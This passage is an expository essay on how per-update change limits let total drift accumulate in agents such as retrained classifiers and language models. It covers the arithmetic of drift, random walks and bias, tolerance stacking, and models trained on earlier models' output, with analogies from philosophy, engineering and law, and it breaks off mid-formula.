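# How small permitted changes add up: per-step tolerances and total drift in an agent

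## A limit on each step and a limit on the total

An agent that stays in service for long usually changes. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, such as a trained classifier, the software in a medical device, or a person. Developers retrain the classifier on newer data, the manufacturer revises the software, and the person has a change of mind. A rule to keep such change within limits can restrict how far each new version may differ from the one just before it, or how far any version may differ from the original. One small change will usually satisfy both kinds of rule, but over many changes the two permit very different amounts of total change. Arithmetic can mostly determine how much total change a per-step limit permits.

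Suppose a lender uses a program to approve or refuse loan applications. Before each update goes live, its developers run the current and new versions on the same file of 10,000 old applications and count the decisions that differ. The rule allows at most 100 differences, or 1% of the file, which we'll call 1 unit. Over several years the developers make 100 updates, all of which pass. How far can the program now be from the original version?

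If each update reverses 100 decisions that no earlier update reversed, the latest version makes the opposite decision from the original on every applicant, which is the largest possible difference. The latest version could also be identical to the original, if every second update restored the 100 decisions that the update before it reversed. In both cases the developers carried out every check correctly, and the log shows 100 updates of 1 unit each.

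Machine-learning researchers call this measure predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it as the proportion of examples in a sample on which two successively trained models give different predictions. A rule meant to protect behaviour has to measure individual decisions like this, because neither an overall score nor the size of an edit reliably shows how much behaviour has changed. In the paper's example, one classifier is right 90% of the time and its successor 91%. Churn is 1% if the successor keeps every right answer and adds a few, but 19% if the two make their mistakes on entirely different examples. Retraining a neural network after a minor change, or after no change at all, can also alter its predictions, a problem that *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) sets out to reduce.

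### Definitions and the basic inequality

| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The agent as it stands between two changes; the original is version 0 | $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$ |
| Distance | A number for how much two versions differ | $d(x, y)$ |
| Step | The distance between a version and the next | $d(x_{i-1}, x_i)$ |
| Per-step tolerance | The largest step the rule allows | $d(x_{i-1}, x_i) \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$ |
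| Path length | The sum of the sizes of all steps, whatever their directions | $L_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_{i-1}, x_i)$ |
| Total drift | The distance between the current version and the original | $D_N = d(x_0, x_N)$ |
| Total bound | A limit on the distance from the original | $D_N \le \Delta$ for every $N$ |

$N$ is the number of steps so far. In the loan example, $\varepsilon$ is 1 unit, $N$ is 100 and the path length is 100 units, while the total drift could be anywhere from 0 to 100 units.

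The arithmetic needs one property of the distance, the triangle inequality: the direct distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For churn, one can check this by hand. Take an application on which versions A and C disagree. With only two possible decisions, or with any number of them, version B cannot agree with both A and C, so B disagrees with at least one of them on that application. Every disagreement between A and C therefore turns up again between A and B or between B and C, and the A–C count cannot exceed the A–B count plus the B–C count. (Some popular measures of change lack this property, and their totals grow differently.)

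Now apply the inequality repeatedly. After two steps,

$$d(x_0, x_2) \le d(x_0, x_1) + d(x_1, x_2).$$

A third step adds at most its own length, since $d(x_0, x_3) \le d(x_0, x_2) + d(x_2, x_3)$, and the same holds for every step after it. Total drift is thus at most the path length. Each of the $N$ terms in the path length is at most $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$D_N \le L_N \le N\varepsilon.$$

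Drift equals path length when no step undoes any part of another. Path length equals $N\varepsilon$ when every step uses its whole allowance. The program that ended up reversing all 10,000 decisions met both conditions, and the one that went back and forth met only the second.

The inequality guarantees that after 100 updates of at most 1 unit each, total drift cannot exceed 100 units. It also gives the number of updates that are safe without any further check. If the lender can accept a total drift of $\Delta = 10$ units, the first ten updates cannot break that limit, because $N\varepsilon \le \Delta$ as long as $N \le \Delta/\varepsilon$. From the eleventh update on, the per-step rule alone no longer guarantees it. Ten updates take ten months for a lender that updates monthly and ten days for one that retrains every night. Because the tolerance limits change per update, a team that releases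 twice as often doubles the drift it permits per year without changing the rule.

The inequality cannot give a ceiling that holds for every $N$. For any total bound $\Delta$ and any fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, $N\varepsilon$ exceeds $\Delta$ once $N$ is large enough. Halving the tolerance only doubles the number of steps this takes. The loan program has a ceiling of 100 units only because the file holds 10,000 decisions, and a program at that ceiling has reversed all of them.

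A limit on the total still allows sudden jumps. Two versions can each lie within $\Delta$ of the original but on opposite sides of it, so they may be as much as $2\Delta$ apart. With $\Delta = 10$ units, one version may reverse 1,000 of the original decisions, and the next may restore those and reverse a different 1,000. Both versions are within the limit, but 2,000 decisions change in one step. A lender who worries about sudden jumps as well as slow drift needs a limit on each step and a limit on the total.

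### Why "close enough to count as the same" does not carry along a chain

People who approve updates rarely add up the changes. They more naturally think of a program with 1% of its decisions changed as the same program for practical purposes. By that reasoning, each month's version is the same as the previous one, so the hundredth is the same as the original.

An approver who checks that two things are within $\varepsilon$ of each other and records them as "the same" makes a mistake, because sameness is transitive and closeness is not. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But on a ruler with a tolerance of 1, the points 0 and 2 are too far apart, even though each is within tolerance of 1.

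Philosophers know the resulting argument as the sorites paradox, from the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The first premise is that a million grains of wheat make a heap, and the second is that taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. The paradox requires an ordered series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a description that is true at one end and false at the other. A log of small updates can easily be such a series, and "still the program we approved" is the sort of description that fits. The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on everyday cases, such as the dieter for whom one chocolate makes no difference worth caring about.

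In *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, Wright (1975) gave reasons why people often cannot draw a line for a vague word and stick to it without spoiling the word. Wright calls a predicate tolerant when there is, in the respect that decides whether it applies, "a degree of change too small to make any difference". "Heap" is tolerant because people apply it at a glance and cannot see a difference of one grain that way. "Red" is tolerant because people learn it from samples and apply it from memory, and they cannot remember the finest differences of shade. "Child" is tolerant for a moral reason. Adults demand more of an adolescent than of a child, and it would be unfair to make that difference depend on a single heartbeat. The approver's position is close to this last case, because refusing an update that reverses 100 decisions looks arbitrary, and often is, when an earlier update that reversed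 100 was approved.

Wright considers the objection that a word like "heap" may have a sharp boundary whose location nobody has settled. Two neighbouring states can agree that a border runs between them without agreeing where, and one pace could still take a traveller across it. Likewise, removing one particular grain might turn a heap into a non-heap. Wright rejects the comparison because he thinks the purposes of these words require them to tolerate small changes, not merely to leave the boundary unsettled. But then anyone who consistently followed the rules for "red" along a series of patches would end up calling an orange patch red. Wright concludes that speakers cannot simply be following such rules.

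Most later writers think the paradoxical argument fails, but they disagree about where. Some think one of the steps is false because there is a sharp line, though nobody can know where it is. In *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024) defend a logic that accepts every tolerant step but doesn't allow the steps to be chained together. They compare it with the view of the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who replaces tolerance with a weaker principle called closeness. Under this principle, if two people differ imperceptibly in height, "is tall" must be nearly as true of one as of the other. Closeness limits how much a statement's truth can change at each step, but a statement can still lose a thousandth of its truth each time and be wholly false after a thousand steps.

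An approver does not have to choose between these theories, because none of them implies that the result is acceptable if every step was. People are tempted to make that inference when a rule limits only individual steps.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce turned the same pattern into a model of choice. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) dropped that assumption and built a theory around the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. His example, which Suzuki retells in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), uses 401 cups of coffee. The first holds one cube of sugar, each later cup holds a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last holds five. A drinker who prefers one cube to five will still be indifferent between neighbouring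 cups.

In the version of the model that Suzuki uses, each option $x$ has a utility $u(x)$, and the person prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when

$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold. Differences of $\delta$ or less leave the person indifferent. Suppose, to put a number on it, that each extra cube costs this drinker one unit of utility and that $\delta$ is half a unit. Someone who tastes each cup against the one before will go through all 400 steps, from one cube to five, without an objection. Someone with the same palate who keeps the first cup on the table and tastes every later cup against it will object after 51 steps, when the difference first exceeds half a cube. Sharper senses are not what makes the second drinker object. The first drinker makes a stepwise comparison, while the second has a fixed reference, a stored version against which to check every later one.

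Luce's $\delta$ is a limit of perception and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance set by a rule, but both let small changes add up over a chain of steps. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the smallest change a reviewer can notice, the reviewer will correctly find nothing wrong at any step, even though the total drift may be too large.

### Why people use stepwise rules anyway

Despite the advantages of a limit on the total, people often limit each step instead, and they have decent reasons. The most obvious is convenience. A limit on each step compares a new version with the last one, which is already running, is familiar to its operators, and has its outputs in yesterday's records. A limit on the total requires a comparison with the original, which may be years old and may depend on data formats or other software that nobody maintains any more.

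Small changes are also easy to inspect. A reviewer can read 100 reversed decisions in a few days and check whether each reversal makes sense, but nobody will do that for 6,000. If complaints rise after an update, the cause is probably among the 100 decisions that changed, and the developers can go back one version while they look for it.

Some harms also come from the individual step, and comparing each version with the one before it is the right way to measure them. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, study how to train a new model under an explicit limit on churn relative to the model it replaces, because a retrained model that behaves very differently can do damage in the systems that depend on it. They show that such a limit is equivalent to a form of distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the old one's outputs. Adam, Haibe-Kains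 and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, point out that an update can raise overall accuracy and still get cases wrong that the previous version got right, which erodes users' trust. A loan officer who has learned where last month's version is reliable can be misled where the new version differs from it, but not by differences from a version retired before the officer joined the firm.

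The last reason is that people expect an agent to develop. Suppose the first loan program was right 70% of the time and the current one is right 95% of the time. For accuracy to rise that much, at least 25% of the decisions on the file must have changed. A total bound of 10 units would have blocked the improvement. A stepwise rule allows it over 25 or more updates, with a chance to review each one, but it also allows an equally large decline on the same terms.

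How much of the allowance $N\varepsilon$ an agent uses depends on what produces the steps. Wright compares using tolerant words to a public-spirited citizen's dealings with the tax authorities: a tax system may work well partly because it has loopholes and people refrain from exploiting them. Per-step limits depend on similar restraint. There are three cases. In directed change, the steps tend to point the same way, so they add up. In undirected change, they have no preferred direction and partly cancel. In the third, an optimizer, a process that searches for the permitted change that scores best on some goal, chooses every step to fall just under the threshold.

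## Changes in one direction add up in proportion to their number

Under a per-step limit, an agent drifts furthest from its original when every update makes the largest permitted change in the same direction. Suppose the lender's program gives an applicant's postcode a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means that it ignores the postcode and 1 that it uses nothing else. The weight starts at 0, and each update raises it by the maximum allowed, $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Total drift after $N$ updates is $0.01N$. It reaches 1 after 100 updates, when the program decides by postcode alone, although no reviewer has seen a change larger than 0.01.

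Only full-sized steps in one direction reach the full $N\varepsilon$, but growth in proportion to $N$ requires much less. Suppose the rule covers several weights at once and measures a step by ordinary straight-line distance. A step at 60° to some fixed direction still advances half its length in that direction. If every step advances at least $c\varepsilon$ along one direction, for some fraction $c$ above zero, then

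$$cN\varepsilon \le D_N \le N\varepsilon.$$

Undersized or slightly off-course steps make the drift slower, but it still keeps pace with the number of steps.

When drift is measured by counting changed decisions, steps point the same way if no update touches a decision that an earlier one already changed. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proves an additive bound on this kind of drift for language models. Before training an update, the developer declares the kinds of input on which it should change the model's decisions. Any decision that changes elsewhere counts as leakage. Outside all the declared regions, the share of inputs on which the latest model disagrees with the original is at most the sum of the leakages. With 5% leakage per update, the bound reaches 100% after about 20 updates and is then useless.

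Usama and Qadir also applied four updates in a row to two language models, and drift reached 19.0% for a Qwen model and 41.1% for a Llama model. When they applied each update alone to the original models, the leakages added up to about 53% for Qwen and 94% for Llama. The comparison is rough because each leakage refers to a slightly different set of inputs. Drift probably fell short of these totals partly because updates mostly flip decisions on which the model was nearly undecided, and separate updates flip many of the same ones. Later updates can also undo earlier ones, as happened over seven rounds of training in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026). So $N\varepsilon$ is a worst case, but it would be unwise to count on the shortfall. When Usama and Qadir applied the four updates to the Qwen model in a different order, drift peaked at 56.3%.

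### The time to cross a total bound

An agent that takes full steps in one direction reaches a total bound of $\Delta$ after $\Delta/\varepsilon$ steps. It would reach a limit of 0.25 on the postcode weight after 25 updates.

A missile-defence failure in the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when nobody does this division. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, the Patriot system's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count into seconds. The loss was about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, always in the same direction. After the system had run for one hour, the radar's search area for an incoming missile was off by about 7 metres. After 20 hours it was off by 137 metres, and after 100 hours by 687.

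Two weeks before the failure, the Army received Israeli data showing that the radar's search area had shifted by 20% after 8 hours, or 2.5% an hour. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the system would lose its target. The Army did not calculate this limit from the data. It warned operators about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track a Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

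A clock with half the error would have reached the same limit after 40 hours, and the battery ran for 100 hours.

### Why a tighter tolerance only buys time

Let $f$ be the number of changes per month. Directed drift then grows by up to $\varepsilon f$ a month, and the earliest time at which it can reach the total bound is

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon f}.$$

With one update of 0.01 a month, the postcode weight reaches 0.25 after 25 months. Halving the tolerance while doubling the number of updates per month leaves that date unchanged, so controlling drift requires limiting the tolerance multiplied by the number of updates per unit of time. A tolerance that shrinks fast enough from one update to the next can keep the total drift finite, unlike a fixed tolerance.

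Developers can cancel out a tighter tolerance this way without bad intentions, because they have the same work to deliver and so split it into smaller, more frequent updates. A change of size $s$ that the rule forbids in one step is allowed in $s/\varepsilon$ steps, rounded up. If the lender's developers want to reverse 1,000 decisions and the rule allows 100 per update, they need ten updates. When a change is hard to split because a half-finished version would not work, they can often still apply the whole change to a tenth of the applicants at a time.

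Public procurement law has to deal with the same manoeuvre. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) allows public buyers to modify a contract in certain cases without inviting new bids. A modification made necessary by unforeseen circumstances may raise the price by up to 50% of the original contract's value, and the limit applies to each successive modification separately. Three such modifications could take a contract from €1 million to €2.5 million. Apparently to prevent this, the directive adds that consecutive modifications "shall not be aimed at circumventing this Directive". But that rule depends on the buyer's intentions, so three modifications made in good faith could still raise the price by the same amount.

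For minor modifications, the directive instead limits the "net cumulative value" of all changes, which must stay below 10% of the initial value for services and supplies, or 15% for construction works. A buyer therefore gains nothing by splitting a change into smaller ones. Because the value is net, a price cut offsets an earlier increase, so the rule limits total drift rather than path length.

Australian takeover law limits how fast a large investor can increase a holding. An investor with more than 20% of a company's votes generally cannot buy more without making a takeover bid. *Regulatory Guide 6* (2026), from the companies regulator ASIC, describes an exception for investors who have held at least 19% for six months. They may raise their holding to at most 3 percentage points above its level six months earlier. A hundred small purchases within six months therefore can't add up to more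 than one large purchase could. Over longer periods the increases do add up, and an investor can go from 20% to 50% in ten steps, or about five years.

Few investors go that far. *Evaluating Creeping Acquisitions* (da Silva Rosa, Kingsbury and Yermack, 2015) examined 242 cases from 2003 to 2013 in which investors used the exception. The median gain was 3 points, equal to a single full step. But James Packer raised his stake in the gaming company Crown from 37% to 50% in three years, a gain of 13 points out of the 18 the rule allowed. The rule's supporters had argued in parliament in 1980 that it gave other investors an indication of what was coming, and da Silva Rosa and colleagues found no pressing reason to change it. Britain's version allowed only 1% a year above a 30% threshold, but Britain repealed it in 1998, after Emerson Electric had used it to take control of another company. A slow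 rate gives other people time to react, but that helps only if they are watching and able to act.

### Tolerances stated as a percentage

A limit of "1% per update" can mean 1% of the original value or 1% of the current one. Suppose the lender's average loan starts at $10,000 and every update raises it by the maximum. If the percentage refers to the original, each update adds $100, and the average is $20,000 after 100 updates. If it refers to the current value, each increase enlarges the base for the next one, and the result is

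$$10{,}000 \times 1.01^{100} \approx 27{,}048.$$

Cuts behave differently. A hundred cuts of $100 bring the average loan to zero. A hundred cuts of 1% of the current value leave

$$10{,}000 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3{,}660,$$

because each cut is smaller than the last. A percentage of the current value is therefore the looser rule for increases and the stricter one for decreases. The average loan doubles after 70 updates instead of 100, and halves after 69 instead of 50.

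Compound increases also follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because each 1% increase adds the same amount, about 0.00995, to the natural logarithm of the average loan. Taking smaller, more frequent steps doesn't reduce the total change here either: 200 increases of 0.5% multiply the original by 2.71, compared with 2.70 for 100 increases of 1%.

A rule can avoid compounding by calculating each limit from the original value, as the European Union does with its 50% limit. If the contract has an indexation clause, which adjusts the price over time, the EU limit is calculated from the updated price instead.

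### Replacing an agent's parts

Sometimes a step replaces part of the original. The classic example is the Ship of Theseus. Plutarch, in *Life of Theseus, 23*, writes that the Athenians preserved Theseus's galley by taking out old timbers "from time to time" and putting in sound ones. Philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship.

Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in 1655, in a passage that Pomona College reproduces. If someone kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order, there would be two ships, each with a claim to be the original. Hobbes answered that whether something stays the same depends on what its name refers to. A city stays the same if its acts come from the same institution, whoever its citizens are. "Ship" refers to matter in a certain shape, so a ship with some of its planks replaced is only partly the same ship. If Hobbes is right about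 ships, the share of original planks left is a sensible measure of how much of the ship remains.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask when, if ever, the original AI agent ceases to exist as it receives updated weights, a modified system prompt and new conversational context over time. They don't think psychological continuity settles how much change the agent can survive. They also point out that a corporation legally persists even if every part of it changes. Arithmetic can determine how many of the original parts are left, but it can't settle these questions.

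Take an agent with 100 parts and replace one at each step. If the owner replaces a different part each time, $100 - N$ originals remain after $N$ steps, and none after 100. Now suppose the owner picks the part at random each time, sometimes hitting one that is already a replacement. Any given original part escapes a single pick with probability 99/100, so it survives $N$ picks with probability $0.99^N$. The expected number of originals left is

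$$100 \times 0.99^{N}.$$

| Replacements | Originals left, different part each time | Originals left on average, random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 4.9 |

The factor is 0.99, as with the shrinking loans, because each pick removes on average 1% of the originals that remain. With $k$ originals left, it takes $100/k$ picks on average to hit one of them, so the last few take a long time to remove. The last one alone takes an average of 100 picks, out of about 519 to remove them all.

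Counting parts treats them as equally important, which they may not be. *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus* defends the view that the original ship survives restoration if its old parts are destroyed, provided none was too significant. Losing one important part could change an agent's behavior much more than losing 60 unimportant ones.

Replacing parts at random still produces a large total change, because no pick ever brings an old part back. Random order slows the removal of originals only because some picks land on parts that are already new. This makes almost no difference over the first ten replacements, and after 100, about 63 of the original parts are gone. By comparison, 100 undirected steps of one unit that could cancel would typically leave a drift of only about 10 units. Random order keeps drift low only if later steps can undo earlier ones, as when an update restores a loan decision that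 a previous update reversed.

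## Random changes grow with the square root, until a small bias takes over

Suppose the lender's program also gives a weight to the applicant's age. A positive weight favours older applicants, and a negative one favours younger applicants. The weight starts at 0, and each monthly retraining moves it up or down by 0.01, as unpredictably as a coin toss. After 100 updates, it would reach 1 or −1 only if every update had moved it in the same direction. Typically it will be about 0.1 from where it started, a tenth as far.

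### Where the square root comes from

With two steps, $a$ and $b$, the squared drift is

$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab.$$

If steps $a$ and $b$ both have size 0.01, then $a^2$ and $b^2$ are 0.0001 each, whatever the signs of the steps. The cross term $2ab$ is 0.0002 if the steps go in the same direction and −0.0002 if they don't. Both cases are equally likely, so the cross term averages zero and the squared drift averages 0.0002. The square root of that average is about 0.014, compared with a drift of 0.02 for two steps in the same direction.

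The same expansion works for $N$ steps $s_1, \dots, s_N$, and for agents with many weights:

$$D_N^2 = |s_1 + \dots + s_N|^2 = \sum_{i} |s_i|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} s_i \cdot s_j.$$

The dot stands for the product of two steps' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For full-sized steps, the first sum is $N\varepsilon^2$. If nobody can predict a step's direction from the steps before it, every term in the second sum averages zero, so

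$$\text{mean of } D_N^2 = N\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{typical drift} = \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

"Typical" here means the root mean square, the square root of the average squared drift. For coin tosses, the average distance is about 20% smaller. In directed change, every cross term equals $\varepsilon^2$ instead of averaging zero. A hundred steps have 100 squares and 9,900 cross terms (counting each pair twice), so the cross terms make up nearly all of the squared drift. The derivation uses straight-line distance, and other measures, such as the number of changed decisions, can grow differently.

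The gap is even wider in the time taken to reach a limit. Suppose the lender wants the age weight to stay between −1 and 1. Steps of 0.01 in one direction reach a limit after 100 updates, while random steps of that size take 10,000 on average. If distance is counted in steps, each update raises the average squared distance by 1. The squared distance at either limit is $100^2$, so the average number of updates must be 10,000. With monthly updates, random steps take about 833 years on average, compared with a little over eight years for steps in one direction.

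A tighter tolerance also helps more against random change than against directed change. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the time directed change takes to reach the same total drift, to 200 updates, but quadruples the time random change takes, to 40,000.

Real updates may come in streaks, for instance because developers spread one change over several releases. *Martingale Approach to Gambler's Ruin Problem for Correlated Random Walks* (2025) gives a formula for steps that repeat the previous direction with probability $p$. If the edges are $A$ and $B$ steps away from the start, the average time to reach one of them is

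$$AB\,\frac{1-p}{p} + (A+B)\,\frac{2p-1}{2p}.$$

With both edges 100 steps away, the formula gives 10,000 updates for $p = 0.5$, 3,400 for $p = 0.75$ and 1,200 for $p = 0.9$. At $p = 1$ the walk never turns round, and the result is the directed time of 100. If streaks do end, drift over long periods still grows with $\sqrt{N}$. At $p = 0.9$, where a streak lasts ten updates on average, the drift is about three times that of independent steps.

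### A limit on bad luck

A typical drift of 0.1 doesn't rule out an unlucky run that goes much further. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of such runs. For drift in one given direction, it states that

$$\Pr[\text{drift} \ge t] \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2N\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

To find the drift that has at most a 5% chance, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $t$:

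$$t = \varepsilon\sqrt{2N\ln 20} \approx 2.45\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

For 100 steps of 0.01, $t$ is about 0.245, against a worst case of 1. According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), the same bound also covers the highest point the walk reaches along the way, so a lender who checks the weight every month doesn't need a wider margin. Allowing for drift in both directions raises the 5% limit to about 0.27. The inequality is conservative. For plain coin tosses, the true chance of drifting 0.245 or more after 100 steps is about 0.6%.

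The inequality has two conditions. No step may exceed $\varepsilon$, which a per-step rule ensures. Each step must also average zero given everything that has happened so far, which makes the sequence of positions a martingale. The steps don't have to be independent. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* gives the example of a gambler who may bet up to one unit on each fair toss. She can bet less after a loss, or stop altogether, and the inequality still holds because nothing she does changes the odds of the next toss.

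A per-step rule can't ensure that second condition, because it limits the size of each step but not its direction. A lender who relies on the figure of 0.245 is therefore assuming something about what causes the updates. If that assumption is wrong, the only guarantee left is that total drift won't exceed the worst case, $N\varepsilon$.

### One formula for both kinds of growth

Most real updates probably lie somewhere between a coin toss and a march in one direction. Let $c$ be the average cosine between two different steps. It is 1 if all steps point the same way and 0 if they have no shared direction. Each cross term in the expansion then averages $\varepsilon^2 c$, and there are $N(N-1)$ of them, so

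$$\text{mean of } D_N^2 = \varepsilon^2\,[N + N(N-1)c].$$

For steps of size 1, the typical drift is:

| Average cosine $c$ | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,005 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 3,164 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A cosine of 0.01 between two updates corresponds to an angle of 89.4°, which is hard to tell from a right angle. This bias increases the drift by about 40% after 100 steps and tenfold after 10,000. For any fixed $c$ above zero, the drift eventually grows in proportion to $N$, at about $\varepsilon\sqrt{c}$ per step.

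The average cosine has to include pairs of steps that are far apart in time. In the example of streaks with $p = 0.9$, neighbouring steps have an average cosine of 0.8, but the average for all pairs over 10,000 steps is only about 0.0008. A developer who compares each update only with the previous one could mistake streaks for a lasting trend. They could also miss a lasting trend with $c = 0.01$, which would hardly show in such a comparison.

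The average cosine of 100 steps can fall only slightly below zero, to −1/99, because squared drift can't be negative. Updates that alternately raise and lower the age weight by the same amount reach that minimum, and their drift after 100 steps is zero.

### When the bias overtakes the noise

A lasting trend usually comes from a bias $\mu$, the average of the steps along one direction. Around that average the steps have a random variation $\sigma$, their standard deviation. After $N$ steps the bias has moved the agent by $N\mu$, while the random part has typically moved it by $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The two are equal when

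$$N\mu = \sigma\sqrt{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N^* = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the crossover comes after 100 steps.

| Steps | Typical random drift | Drift from bias |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Halving the bias moves the crossover to 400 steps, and a bias of 0.01 moves it to 10,000, but any nonzero bias eventually takes over. The bias can be unintentional. A team that trains several random candidates each month and releases the one that scores best creates a bias by selection, even if the candidates themselves have none.

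The bias is hard to detect early. After 25 updates, the typical total drift is 5.6 with the bias and 5 without it. If the random part follows a bell curve, there is about a three in ten chance that the agent has drifted in the direction opposite to the bias. A lender who concluded from this early record that drift grows with the square root of the number of updates would expect about 100 units of drift after 10,000 updates, but the actual figure would be about 1,000.

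Detecting the bias with a test takes longer than reaching the crossover. The average of $N$ steps has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so at the crossover the true bias is exactly one standard error from zero. Statisticians usually ask for about two, which takes $4N^*$ steps. In the example that is 400 steps, by which time the bias has moved the agent 40 units. A bias of 0.05 would take 1,600 steps to reach the same standard and would have moved the agent 80 units. In general the drift by that point is $4\sigma^2/\mu$, so a weaker bias moves the agent more slowly but farther before a test is likely to detect it.

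Developers can sometimes find a bias sooner by recording the direction of each update as well as its size. Suppose an agent has 10,000 weights and the random part of each update spreads evenly over them. The cosine between two random updates then has a standard deviation of 0.01. Twenty-five updates form 300 pairs, and without a bias the average cosine over those pairs would nearly always lie within about 0.001 of zero. An average of 0.01 would therefore reveal a bias long before it contributed much to the total drift. Real updates may concentrate on a few weights, which would weaken this test.

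### How engineers add up tolerances

Mechanical engineers face the same problem when they assemble parts. Suppose 16 parts lie end to end, and each may be up to 0.1 mm longer or shorter than its design length. The worst-case method calculates the error if every part is at its limit in the same direction, which here is 1.6 mm. Whitney (2004), in lecture notes on mechanical assembly, points out that this method assumes all errors are at their extremes at once, so the total error grows linearly with the number of parts.

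Engineers who find the worst-case total too pessimistic use the root-sum-square method instead. They square the tolerances, add the squares and take the square root, which for 16 parts gives $0.1 \times \sqrt{16} = 0.4$ mm. If ±0.1 mm covers three standard deviations of each part's length, ±0.4 mm does the same for the assembly. A designer can then allow a much smaller gap, or keep the same gap and use cheaper parts.

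Whitney notes that this method assumes zero mean shift, meaning that the parts are on average exactly the right length. But a badly set machine can produce a batch of parts that are all slightly too long. Whitney's slides describe such a process as "consistent but consistently wrong". Every part may pass inspection, but the errors add up instead of cancelling.

One common correction treats the two kinds of error separately. Suppose the average length may be off by 0.02 mm and the individual parts vary by up to 0.08 mm around that average, so that each part still stays within 0.1 mm. The engineer adds the shifts as in the worst case and the variation by root-sum-square:

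$$16 \times 0.02 + 0.08 \times \sqrt{16} = 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 \text{ mm}.$$

That is 60% more than the uncorrected figure, although the shift takes up only a fifth of each part's tolerance. With 64 parts, the shifts contribute 1.28 mm and the variation 0.64 mm, for a corrected total of 1.92 mm. The uncorrected figure would be 0.8 mm, less than half of that total.

Engineers have an advantage over the lender in this calculation because they know how many parts the assembly will have before they choose the tolerance. An agent that stays in service has no fixed number of updates.

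### Models trained on the output of earlier models

Errors can add up in this way when each generation of a machine learning model learns from text or images that the previous generation produced. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline "model collapse" and named three sources of error. The main one is that a finite sample never reproduces its source exactly, so rare cases drop out by chance. The other two are the limits of what a model can represent and imperfections in the training procedure. Sampling error is often random in direction, while the other two can be systematic and so act as a bias.

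Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the output of the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The first model scored 34 on the original text. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original data, but performance fell only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of it. The runs that kept some original data also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

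Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that new data usually join the old data instead of replacing them. They compared the two cases mathematically for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $m$ the number of data points added per round, $s^2$ the variance of the noise and $N$ the number of rounds. If each round's data replace the earlier data, the expected squared error is

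$$\frac{s^2 d}{m-d-1} \times N,$$

a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues took from earlier work. If all data stay in the training set, including the original data, they proved that it is

$$\frac{s^2 d}{m-d-1} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{N^2}\right) \le \frac{s^2 d}{m-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Replacing the data each round produces a random walk. The squared error grows with $N$, so the typical distance from the truth grows with $\sqrt{N}$. After 100 rounds the squared error is 100 times that of the first model. If all the data are kept, it is 1.63 times as large and never exceeds 1.65 times, because the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the training set when they arrive, so their noise is divided by $i$ and its square by $i^2$. Generating more synthetic data without keeping the old data slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If each round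 discards everything earlier but generates as much data as would have accumulated, the squared error grows like the logarithm of $N$.

Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, and stayed as good or improved when the data accumulated. But the error of a model that generated images of faces kept rising when data accumulated, though much more slowly.

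The bound of 1.65 also depends on noise that averages zero. Suppose each round of synthetic data adds the same systematic error $b$. If the data are replaced, the bias adds up to $99b$ after 100 rounds. If they accumulate, the formula that Gerstgrasser and colleagues derive for the fitted model gives

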